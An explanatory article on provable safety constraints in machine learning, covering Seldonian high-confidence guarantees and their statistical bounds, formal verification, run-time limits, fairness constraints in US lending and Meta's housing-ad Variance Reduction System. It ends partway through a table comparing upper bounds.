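# Deploying provable safety constraints in machine learning systems

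## What a provable safety constraint promises

A provable safety constraint is a stated limit on a machine learning system's behaviour, together with a mathematical argument that the system stays within that limit if certain assumptions hold. It might limit how often a model misses a tumour, how differently a lender treats two groups of applicants, or how close a car drives to the one in front. The argument takes one of three forms, each narrower than the word "provable" suggests. A *statistical guarantee* bounds average behaviour or an error rate, with a stated probability. *Formal verification* proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set. A *run-time limit* is a separate check that blocks or replaces an action while the system operates.

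A lender deciding whether to release a model that predicts loan repayment can't rely on accuracy alone, because a model can predict well overall and still turn down one group far more often than another. A clinic has the same problem with an accurate tumour classifier. If malignant tumours are rare, the classifier can miss many of them and still be right almost all the time.

### Testing, penalties and constraints

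The lender can test the model on held-out data, meaning records that nobody used to train it. Suppose the lender's policy allows a gap of up to 5 percentage points between two groups' approval rates. If there are 500 held-out applicants from each group, and the model approves 60% of one group and 56% of the other, the gap is 4 points and the model appears to pass. But this gap is only an estimate, because a different thousand applicants would have given a different one. A standard calculation puts the 95% upper bound on the true gap at about 9 points, so the lender still has to decide how far to trust the estimate.

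Engineers also test large neural networks by looking for faults. They generate inputs that exercise as many parts of the network as possible and check for failures. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that the usual measures of coverage correlate only weakly with defects, so finding no failures is weak evidence that the network has no defects.

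A second option is to change the training. Ordinary training minimises prediction error, while penalised training minimises error plus λ times harm, where λ is a weight the developer picks. This is easy and very common, but λ sets how much accuracy to trade for a reduction in harm. It doesn't directly set the level of harm, which is what the lender's policy specifies.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use a simple example to show that replacing a constraint with a penalty can make the correct solution unreachable. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, on condition that sin(x) is at most, say, 0.5. Cosine falls as x grows and sine rises, so the best permitted answer is x = π/6, where sin(x) is exactly 0.5. The penalty version drops the condition and minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead. That curve is an arch, so its lowest point is always at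 one end of the range, and no choice of c gives π/6. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos(x).

Real problems need not look like that. But in a small classification experiment where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit 70%. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training until the limit holds hit the target with 15 of 20 settings, at 84% accuracy against 74% for the penalty that came closest. They concede that a finer sweep may well have found a weight that worked, so the experiment is better evidence that penalty weights are laborious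 to tune than that no weight would work.

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues had to do the same work with simulated job applicants. To find that a λ of about 4.9 brought the average disparity between two groups below 0.1, they had to generate far more data than a real employer would have. In a second simulation, of people with type 1 diabetes, an algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar often proposed insulin doses that made low blood sugar more common.

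Ramirez and colleagues also note that lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a written limit from 5 points to 8 is a visible change that somebody can contest. For a regulated lender, this organisational difference may matter more than the geometry. Penalties are still the sensible choice when a quantity has no natural threshold and the developer would like less of it but can tolerate some.

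The remaining option is to require the limit to hold and reject any model that breaks it, however accurate. But a model trained under this constraint can meet the limit on the training records and break it on next month's applicants. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with their own position and add that penalties do no better. The lender needs a claim about people who have not applied yet, so the constraint has to include a probability.

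### The guarantee, symbol by symbol

Thomas and colleagues write the requirement like this:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

- **D** is the whole data set that goes into training. It is random, because another month would have brought the lender other applicants.
- **a** is the learning algorithm, the full procedure that turns data into a model, and **a(D)** is the model that comes out.
- **g** is the *constraint function*, a measure of unwanted behaviour, written so that a model is acceptable when g is zero or less.
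- **Pr** is the probability over random draws of D.
- **δ** is the *failure probability*, the largest accepted chance, over those draws, that the procedure returns a model that breaks the constraint. The *confidence* is 1 − δ.

The *tolerance*, τ, sits inside g. It is the largest amount of the measured harm that the user accepts. If the harm is a gap in approval rates, then g is the gap minus τ, and g is zero or less exactly when the gap is no bigger than τ. A tutorial from UMass, the University of Massachusetts, where the lead author of the *Science* paper works, gives an example with a tolerance of 0.01: take the absolute difference between the false-positive rates for men and women, and subtract 0.01. (The paper itself writes the tolerance as ε.)

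Unlike λ, the tolerance τ is expressed in units the lender already understands, such as percentage points of approval. Lowering τ requires a better-behaved model, while lowering δ requires stronger evidence about the model.

UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes a demonstration on the records of 43,303 students. Three standard methods predicted university grades from entrance exams, and their average errors for men and for women differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the disadvantage of women. Two Seldonian algorithms (algorithms that satisfy the formula above), run with τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, kept the difference within the tolerance. This was research on existing data, and Thomas and colleagues describe their applications as proof of principle and warn against deploying the resulting models as they stand.

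The only random quantity in the formula is the training set D. If δ = 0.05 and someone collected a great many complete training sets and trained a model on each, at most roughly 5% of the models would break the constraint. Any particular model either breaks it or doesn't, and δ is not the share of patients who will come to harm.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the point with a tumour classifier that counts as acceptable if its false-negative rate, the rate at which it calls malignant tumours benign, is at most 0.1%. A clinic that uses an acceptable model on 100,000 malignant tumours should still expect up to 100 missed cancers. If unlucky training data gave the clinic an unacceptable model, it could miss many more, because δ limits only the chance of a violation, not its size.

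An algorithm may return no model when the evidence is thin, and this doesn't count as breaking the constraint. Suppose an algorithm returns no model on 90 data sets out of 100 and returns a model on the other 10, of which 5 are bad. Its failure rate is 5%, which δ = 0.05 allows, yet half of the models that reach a clinic are bad. Nothing suggests that practical algorithms behave this way, but δ alone doesn't rule it out. δ also covers only a single run. Over k runs, the chance of at least one bad model can be as high as kδ, so a lender who retrains every month at δ = 0.05 may face a chance of up to 60% over a year.

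A constraint on an average does not protect each individual. The grade constraint limits the difference between two mean errors, so a model could underrate one woman by a full grade point, overrate another by the same amount, and leave the mean unchanged. In the diabetes simulation, the constraint was that low blood sugar should not become more prevalent than under the initial dosing policy, but any given patient could still have a dangerous night. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) raised a similar objection in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, where they argued that average loss relies on the law of large numbers, while a deployed system handles a finite number of cases, any one of which could be somebody's diagnosis. A more specific g helps, such as one that limits the error rate for each subgroup instead of the overall rate, but it still constrains averages, only over smaller groups.

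### Three kinds of guarantee

A statistical guarantee, such as the formula above, starts from a sample of data, a constraint function, a tolerance and a failure probability δ. It produces a model, or a bound on an error rate, with confidence 1 − δ. It assumes that the data are *independent and identically distributed*. Independent means that one record carries no information about the next. A thousand applications from unrelated households would qualify, but not if a hundred households had submitted ten each. Identically distributed means that every record comes from the same population under the same conditions. For the guarantee to be useful, that must be the population the system will be used on.

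A model can fit the quirks of its training records, so its error on those records tends to be lower than its error on the population. Its error on held-out records is a fair estimate of the population error, provided that nobody adjusts the model after seeing the result.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to establish a guarantee and the data a system encounters in use. For example, a lender might train a model on applications from years of low unemployment before a recession, or a clinic might buy a new scanner. The lender's bound still holds for the old population, but it is no longer very informative about new applicants. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether their method can cover even slight shifts. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that the true source of a training sample may be unknowable, which rules out the standard corrections. They also note that even a representative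 sample can contain almost no examples of rare cases, where the model's behaviour depends on its built-in assumptions.

In strict formal verification, an engineer gives a solver the finished network, a set of inputs and a property, and the solver returns either a proof that the property holds for every input in the set or a counterexample. This involves no such sampling and no δ. For the tumour classifier, the set might be every version of one scan in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount, and the property might be that the label stays the same. Methods that approximate the network are faster but may produce neither a proof nor a counterexample.

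Proofs take much more computation as networks grow. In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues estimated that the approximating methods could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, when leading networks had many millions. A proof guarantees only what is in its *specification*, the exact statement of what to guarantee and over which inputs. The proof about the scan covers only inputs close to that scan. It doesn't show that the original label was right, and it doesn't cover the next patient's scan.

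A run-time limit checks the learned model's output without changing the model. The check takes a proposed action and a reading of the current situation. If the action satisfies a rule, the check allows it. Otherwise, it substitutes a *fallback*, which is a trusted action, model or person. The fallback might be a simpler controller for an aircraft or a car, or it can be a human underwriter for a loan. Varshney and Alemzadeh note, however, that handing decisions to a person doesn't work when they take milliseconds.

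This guarantee holds only if the sensor readings are correct, the rule captures the danger, and the fallback is safe. The rule must also let the system do something useful. Bensalem and colleagues observe that a monitor that passes no input makes any network safe but worthless. They also describe a harder case, in which nobody can write the rule down and the monitor must learn from examples what is unsafe. Its guarantee is then statistical and depends on statistical assumptions.

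### "Modulo assumptions"

Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, commented on an online essay about self-driving cars and suggested calling the whole field "provable safety modulo assumptions". Mathematicians use "modulo" informally to mean "setting aside". The essay's author agreed and retitled it *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*.

The essay proposes building a car's guarantee in layers, starting with an operating-system kernel with verified code, followed by sensors with known failure rates, and then a formal model of responsible driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A neural network could do the driving while simple, provable code restricted its outputs at run time to what the formal model allows. The author acknowledged from the start that the guarantee is conditional. Engineers assume that Newtonian physics is correct and verify that, if it is,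 the car will not crash in a particular situation.

Dietterich objected that the hardest assumption is about perception. A car in an open world meets things its designers never thought of, and he believes no one can guarantee that its internal representation will separate the unfamiliar from the familiar. He would prefer researchers to list their assumptions and measure progress by how far they can shrink the list. The author accepted the objection as a general claim but denied that it defeats the narrower goal of a car that does not *cause* accidents.

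Another commenter called the driving model a toy. Even when every sensor works, a road can be more slippery than the system estimates, or the software can misread the layout of a junction. The author replied that engineers already handle braking and road conditions with failure-rate analysis, and that the formal paper behind the model does deal with pedestrians. The critic answered that the paper assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, but accepted that its proofs are valid. They disagreed about whether real roads resemble the model closely enough for the proofs to matter, and a lender has to answer the same question about next year's applicants.

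The phrase "modulo assumptions" is clumsy, but it prompts a buyer to ask which assumptions a guarantee depends on. Those assumptions differ with the kind of guarantee.

| | Statistical guarantee | Formal verification | Run-time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A data sample, g with its tolerance τ, and δ | A trained network, a property and a set of inputs | A proposed action, the current situation and a rule |
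| What comes out | A model or an error bound, with confidence 1 − δ | A proof for every input in the set, a counterexample, or no answer | The same action, or a fallback |
| Assumption that carries it | Independent data from the population that the system will meet | A specification that covers the inputs and the property that matter | Accurate sensors, an adequate rule and a safe fallback |
| What it leaves open | Harm to individuals within the average; distribution shift | Inputs outside the set; properties outside the specification | Dangers that the rule does not describe |

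## Writing a requirement as a constraint: lending and housing advertising

Suppose the lender's fairness policy is to approve men and women at similar rates. Before anyone can test a model against that policy, someone has to decide what "approve", "men and women" and "similar" mean, and those decisions make up the specification.

### From a sentence to a formula

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, describe software that accepts such a requirement as a line of text, which they call a constraint string:

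abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0

PR is the positive rate, the share of people for whom the model predicts the positive outcome, here approval. The vertical bar means "among", so PR | [Male] is the share of men whom the model approves. The function abs takes the absolute value, so a gap in either direction counts. Everything to the left of "≤ 0" is the constraint function g, and 0.15 is the tolerance τ. If the model approves 62% of men and 50% of women, g is 0.12 − 0.15 = −0.03 and the model is acceptable. If it approves only 45% of women, g is 0.02 and the model fails.

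For each constraint, the user enters the failure probability δ separately from the string. Hoag and colleagues give the example of δ = 0.001, which means 99.9% confidence.

The user also chooses the measure, the groups and the tolerance of 0.15. The users Hoag and colleagues have in mind are doctors, lawyers and hiring managers, who know what unfair treatment looks like in their field but don't build the software. At a lender, the job would probably fall to compliance staff. The toolkit offers five ready-made definitions of fairness and building blocks for writing others, but the user has to judge whether the tolerance should be 0.15 or 0.05, because mathematics can't settle it. With a tolerance of 0.15, a lender could approve 60% of men and 46% of women, and many people wouldn't consider those rates similar.

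It's also easy to get the measure wrong. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, a worked example for the toolkit, uses records of 1,000 German borrowers. Its "positive" prediction is that someone is a high credit risk, so PR is closer to a refusal rate than to an approval rate. The tutorial also limits the ratio between the group rates instead of their difference. The smaller rate divided by the larger must be at least 0.9, with δ = 0.05.

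Which outcome is coded as positive matters a lot for a ratio but has no practical effect on a difference, because a two-point gap in refusals is also a two-point gap in approvals. Suppose a model labels 10% of men and 12% of women as high risk. The ratio is 0.83, so the model fails. But the same predictions approve 90% of men and 88% of women, a ratio of 0.98, which passes. A lender who copied the tutorial's string into a system where "positive" means "approve" would get a much weaker limit and no error message. The tutorial includes a warning that its definitions of fairness may not be the right ones in practice.

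The string also covers only applicants, so it leaves out women who never applied because they expected a refusal. And it covers the model's approvals, which may differ from the final decisions if loan officers can overrule the model.

### Equal approval rates with unequal error rates

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay. (The numbers are invented.) A model approves 600 of each:

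| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 580 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused | 220 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 20 | 60 |
| Would default, refused | 180 | 340 |

The approval gap is zero, so the model passes at any tolerance. But among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 27.5% of the men and only 10% of the women. If the lender applied the same 0.15 tolerance to the gap in this error rate, g would be 0.175 − 0.15 = 0.025, and the model would fail.

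Now suppose a model refuses 10% of the people in each group who would repay and approves 10% of those who would default. It approves 720 + 20 = 740 men and 540 + 40 = 580 women. The error rates are the same for both groups, but the approval gap is 16 percentage points, so the model fails the original constraint.

The conflict is general. Let *t* be the share of good payers the model approves, *f* the share of defaulters it approves, and *p* the share of a group that would repay. The group's approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the approval gap is (*t* − *f*) times the difference between their values of *p*. In this case, the gap is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. It is zero only if both groups repay at the same rate or *t* equals *f*, and a model with *t* equal to *f* is useless because it approves good payers and defaulters equally often.

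A model can satisfy both constraints if the tolerances are loose enough. If the second model refused 12% rather than 10% of the men who would repay, it would approve 72.4% of men, and the approval gap would fall to 14.4 points. It would then meet both constraints at a tolerance of 0.15, but it would refuse 16 more men who would have repaid. Tighter tolerances require more such refusals, or more bad loans, to satisfy both constraints.

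The lender can't decide by mathematics alone which measure to prefer. With equal error rates, applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. But if women default more often because earlier lenders charged them more, a model with equal error rates preserves that disadvantage. Equal approval rates avoid this, but the lender then refuses more creditworthy men.

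A user of the toolkit can impose both constraints at once. Hoag and colleagues explain that if the constraints contradict each other, or if there is too little data, the software returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The tutorial recommends adjusting the training settings first, then considering whether there is too little data or the constraints are too strict. Because the message doesn't identify the cause, the user may have to run further experiments to find it.

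### When the harm has no direct measure

A real lender could not fill in the whole table above, because it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate the second and fourth rows, usually from the records of people it approved, so a guarantee on error rates would apply only to the estimated rates.

Proxies for group membership cause similar problems. Hoag and colleagues imagine an engineer who must predict house prices equally accurately in two zip codes, perhaps because the zip codes correlate with residents' race. Such a constraint can hold between zip codes but fail between racial groups. Suppose applicants are 80% Black and 20% White in one zip code and 20% Black and 80% White in the other, and a lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants in both. The approval rates by zip code are 54% and 66%. With a tolerance of 0.15, this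 12-point gap satisfies the constraint, even though the 20-point gap between Black and White applicants would violate it.

A statistical test could correctly establish the first fact with 99.9% confidence, but collecting more data would only make the lender surer of the zip-code gap. If the lender knew the racial mix, it could compensate by tightening the tolerance. The zip-code gap is 0.6 times the racial gap, so limiting the zip-code gap to 9 points would keep the racial gap within 15. But this works only if the lender treats each race the same way in both places, which it can't confirm from the zip-code totals.

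Other harms are easy to recognise but very hard to express mathematically. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. Any spectator could see that this was bad, but few users could turn it into an inequality about the robot's movements. Developers can instead have people review recorded games, then limit the share of games marked dangerous. This gives the procedure a number to work with, but the guarantee then depends on the reviewers' judgement. It also requires a great many recordings if the injury happens once in 10,000 games. Developers can train a second model on these labels to score new cases, as some do for language models, but that model will also make mistakes.

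### What US lending law permits

An American lender needs to know each applicant's sex to apply the constraint on approval rates, but for most loans it has no record of it. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. Mortgages are the main exception, because regulators require mortgage lenders to collect some of this information for monitoring. The ban hinders deliberate discrimination but also makes it harder for lenders to measure gaps in their approval rates between groups.

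Small-business lending is another partial exception. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued a data-collection rule for it in 2023. KPMG reports that the bureau has since narrowed the rule, effective 30 June 2026.

When lenders can't ask applicants their sex or race, they and their regulators have often estimated it. They can guess sex fairly well from a first name. For race, a common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how often people of each race have a surname with where people of each race live. For example, equal numbers of Black and White Americans might have a certain surname, and a neighbourhood might house 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. If we ignore other groups, an applicant with that surname and address is Black with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

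If the lender then assigns everyone with an estimated probability above 50% to the group, its estimated groups will be mixtures, like the two zip codes, and the measured gap will tend to be too small. The measured gap can also be too large if the people the method misclassifies differ in income or credit history from those it classifies correctly. A constraint on estimated groups needs a margin for this error, because δ doesn't account for it.

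A lender that has the attribute still may not use it freely. ECOA forbids treating an applicant less favourably because of sex or race, and a model that takes sex as an input, or applies a different cut-off to women, risks doing that. A lawyer could argue either way about whether constrained training is differential treatment, because the developer uses sex to choose among possible models, but the chosen model scores applicants without it.

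Lenders who took the risk usually did so because of *disparate impact*, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. Under Regulation B's "effects test", a lender could defend a practice that fell disproportionately on one group by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less disparate practice could reasonably have met that need equally well. Lenders therefore had a reason to look for less discriminatory models by training many versions and checking whether any had a smaller gap between groups at similar accuracy.

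Unlike a constraint, such a search needs no τ or δ. But each measured gap is only an estimate, so when the lender picks the best-looking of many near-identical models, some of its apparent improvement is probably due to chance. The lender needs fresh records to find out how much is real.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026). On 23 April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

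The CFPB proposed removing the effects test in November 2025 and received roughly 64,500 comments, according to HousingWire. It published the final rule, largely unchanged, on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July 2026. Under the rule, ECOA provides no disparate-impact liability. The bureau had already stopped applying the theory. In its spring report to Congress, cited in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB said it was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

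According to Winthrop & Weinstine (2026), the bureau argues in part that the Supreme Court has never held that disparate-impact claims are available under every anti-discrimination law. NCLC replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had supported such claims under ECOA for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

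That uncertainty matters because the CFPB changed only the regulation, not the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a private plaintiff can still ask a court to find an effects test in ECOA. Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims.

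Federal pressure on lenders to find and reduce gaps in approval rates has largely gone, but the ban on differential treatment remains. I therefore expect fewer lenders to accept the legal uncertainty of using sex or race in training to constrain approval rates, even those that would like a smaller gap.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

A settlement set numerical requirements for housing advertising, which lending law has never done for lending. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms showed housing advertisements to audiences that differed by race and sex from those the advertisers had selected. Meta denied wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* records a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and Meta's agreement to build what became the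 Variance Reduction System (VRS). *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, by Meta's civil-rights chief Austin (2023), announced the system's launch for US housing advertisements in January 2023.

The system compares two sets of impressions, an impression being one showing of an advertisement to one user. The *eligible* shares come from users who fit the advertiser's targeting, weighted by how many advertisements of any kind each saw in the past 30 days. The *delivered* shares come from the impressions of the advertisement in question. For each advertisement:

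variance = ½ × the sum, over groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women and Meta delivers 60% of impressions to men, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%, meaning 10% of impressions would have to move from men to women to match the eligible shares. Meta takes sex from users' profiles. It estimates race as Black, Hispanic, White or other using BISG, with added random noise to protect privacy.

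Because the variance adds up differences across groups, a small group can lose a large share of its impressions without raising the variance much. Suppose the eligible shares are 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 10% Black and 10% other, and all the impressions that should have gone to Black users go to White users instead. The variance is again 10%, so the advertisement would meet the 10% threshold even though no Black user had seen it.

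#### How the system changes delivery

Each time Meta could show a user an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisers targeting that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the score that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The action rate is the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advertisement. With a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.10 (in arbitrary units), an advertisement scores 10 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.30 and loses to a rival that scores 0.35. VRS multiplies the bid, so a multiplier of 1.3 would raise the score to 13 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.36, and the advertisement would win.

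Once enough people have seen an advertisement, VRS measures its variance and keeps measuring it as the campaign runs. A trained model then determines whether to raise or lower the bid for a given user. Its inputs are the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's sex or race. Advertisers don't learn what the adjustment was or what it cost them.

The system covers advertisements that advertisers label as housing, employment or credit (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*). Meta also looks for unlabelled advertisements in these categories and refuses to run them without the label.

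#### Targets and results

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced the targets in January 2023. They apply to *coverage*, the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within a threshold, and rose in three stages during 2023. For example, the share of larger advertisements within the 10% threshold for sex had to reach 82.6% by April, 87.2% by August and 91.7% by December.

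Meta reports every four months to Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays and the Justice Department approved. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Variance threshold | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
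| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures. It also assumed the worst about advertisements with small samples or inconsistent counts, and every result still met its target, with the narrowest margin being 2.9 points. But Imana and colleagues point out that a reviewer with no access to the internal data and no test advertisements of its own can do little to check whether the totals are right.

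These are measured targets, and VRS carries no statistical guarantee. It has a g for each advertisement (for example, the variance minus 0.10) and a tolerance, but no δ. The 91.7% means that up to 8.3% of the larger advertisements may exceed the threshold by any amount; it is not a confidence level. Coverage is counted over advertisements that have already run, and nobody has bounded the probability that it will fall short in the next period.

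Guidehouse refers to 95% confidence only when discussing how many users Meta samples to estimate the eligible audience. At that confidence level, a sample of 385 users is enough to estimate a share to within 5 percentage points, and Meta's expected minimum of 4,500 users narrows this to about 1.5 points. The arrangement still has one practical advantage over a one-time guarantee. Meta can correct an advertisement while it runs, and the reviewer counts again four months later, so neither has to assume that next year's advertisements will resemble this year's.

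#### What an outside test found

Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying advertisements in pairs and labelling one in each pair as housing to switch VRS on. They ran 36 pairs for 24 hours each, with a budget of $20 per advertisement, and drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records. The advertisements were for products and activities such as hair products and golf, because running a real housing advertisement without the label would have broken Meta's rules.

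In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. For sex, it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs. This is good evidence that the system works on its own measure, but Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that used VRS. Because the estimate was their own average, those advertisements were bound to look fairly close to it.

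In the test, advertisements with VRS on also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product advertisement, the gap narrowed while both groups saw less of it. Imana and colleagues then tried splitting an advertisement's budget, which reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost less. The extra expense therefore seems to come more from Meta's design than from the requirement.

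Some of their objections concern the specification. Variance counts impressions instead of people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Coverage gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political advertisements as a stand-in and calculated that a platform allowed to miss the race threshold on 19% of advertisements could exempt 78.9% of all impressions by choosing the ones shown most often. They show that the settlement permits this but do not show that Meta has done it.

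In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended VRS to US employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets don't cover. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under the employment and credit labels, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with VRS off. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, but the result suggests that VRS changes delivery much less where no numerical target has been agreed. The court's oversight of the housing targets was due to end on 27 June 2026, and if it did, those targets are now voluntary too.

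## Training a model under a high-confidence constraint

Guidehouse counts Meta's violations after the advertisements have run, but a clinic can't wait for a classifier to miss tumours. It needs evidence beforehand that the classifier is acceptable. Seldonian algorithms provide this evidence by making the constraint part of training. They return a model only if a test on data kept out of training indicates, at the required confidence, that the model satisfies the constraint.

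Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, lead researcher Philip Thomas explains that Asimov's robots freeze because their laws require certainty that no human will come to harm, whereas Seldon reasons about safety with probabilities. There are many Seldonian algorithms, including a useless one that never returns a model. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the basic design.

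### From data to a model or a refusal

Suppose a clinic wants a classifier that misses at most 5% of malignant tumours. Then g is the miss rate minus 0.05. The clinic has scans of 1,250 malignant tumours, along with many benign ones, and it sets δ = 0.05. (The two figures of 5% are unrelated.)

The algorithm first splits the data into *candidate data*, which it uses for training, and *safety data*, which it sets aside to test the model. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues put 20% in the candidate set and 80% in the safety set. With the same split, the clinic would have 250 malignant tumours for training and 1,000 for the test.

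Next, the algorithm uses the candidate data to choose one model, the *candidate*. It looks for the most accurate model that it predicts will pass the safety test, because the most accurate model overall would often fail. To predict the result, it uses the miss rate on the candidate data to calculate the upper bound the test would give with 1,000 safety cases. This prediction tends to be too optimistic, because the algorithm has fitted the model to the same data. UMass Amherst therefore doubles the margin in the prediction, and calls this "a hack". A poor prediction makes refusals more common but can't weaken the guarantee.

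The safety test then applies the candidate to the safety data and computes an upper bound on g that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the clinic keeps its fallback, perhaps an older classifier or a radiologist. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not work where no existing method is available and a decision is still required.

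### Two upper bounds

The safety test needs a formula that turns an observed average into an upper bound on the true one. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963. It limits the chance that the average of m independent observations falls short of the true average by t or more. That chance is at most exp(−2mt²/b²), where b is the range of the observations, the largest possible value minus the smallest. Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin:

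upper bound = observed average + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Each safety case counts as 1 if the classifier misses the tumour and 0 if it doesn't, so b = 1. Suppose the candidate misses 20 of the 1,000 tumours, or 2%. The margin is √(2.996 / 2,000), or 3.87 percentage points, and the upper bound is 5.87%. This is above the 5% limit, so the algorithm rejects the model even though its observed miss rate is less than half the limit. With 2,000 safety cases and the same 2% miss rate, the margin falls to 2.74 points and the bound to 4.74%, so the model passes, and at that miss rate it needs at least 1,665 cases to do so.

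Hoeffding's inequality is this cautious because it has to hold for every distribution within the range, including one where half the cases are harmful, which makes the average most variable. To pass with 1,000 cases, a classifier can miss no more than 11 tumours. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would miss about 50, so its chance of passing is less than one in a billion, although the clinic was willing to accept a chance of one in 20.

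A tighter bound comes from Student's t distribution and uses the variation in the data:

upper bound = observed average + (s / √m) × t

Here s is the standard deviation of the safety cases, and t is now a multiplier from statistical tables, about 1.65 for large samples at δ = 0.05. For 20 misses in 1,000, s is 0.14 and the margin is 0.73 points. The bound is 2.73%, so the model that failed with Hoeffding's inequality passes easily.

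This bound assumes that the average of the safety cases follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true for large samples, but not exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on assumptions that are reasonable but false. Its failure probability is at most *approximately* δ. They say a designer shouldn't relabel such an algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it is only for data that fit the assumption. They also point out that scientists routinely rely on t-tests, even in high-risk medical research.

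But the approximation can be poor for rare harms and small samples. With 100 safety cases, the t version passes any classifier that misses two tumours or fewer. A classifier with a true miss rate just over 5% would pass about 12% of the time, more than twice the stated δ. With 1,000 cases, it would pass about 6% of the time. In the extreme case, the sample contains no misses, so s and the margin are both zero and the classifier passes however few cases there were. A classifier that misses 6% of tumours has a 29% chance of missing none in a sample of 20.

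When each case is either harmful or harmless, the clinic can use an exact binomial bound instead. This is the harm rate at which the chance of seeing so few harms is exactly δ. It doesn't assume normality, and it is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality, but it can't handle harms measured on a scale, such as errors in predicted grades. For an observed miss rate of 2% and δ = 0.05, the three bounds are:

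| Safety cases | Missed tumours | Hoeffding | Student's t | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
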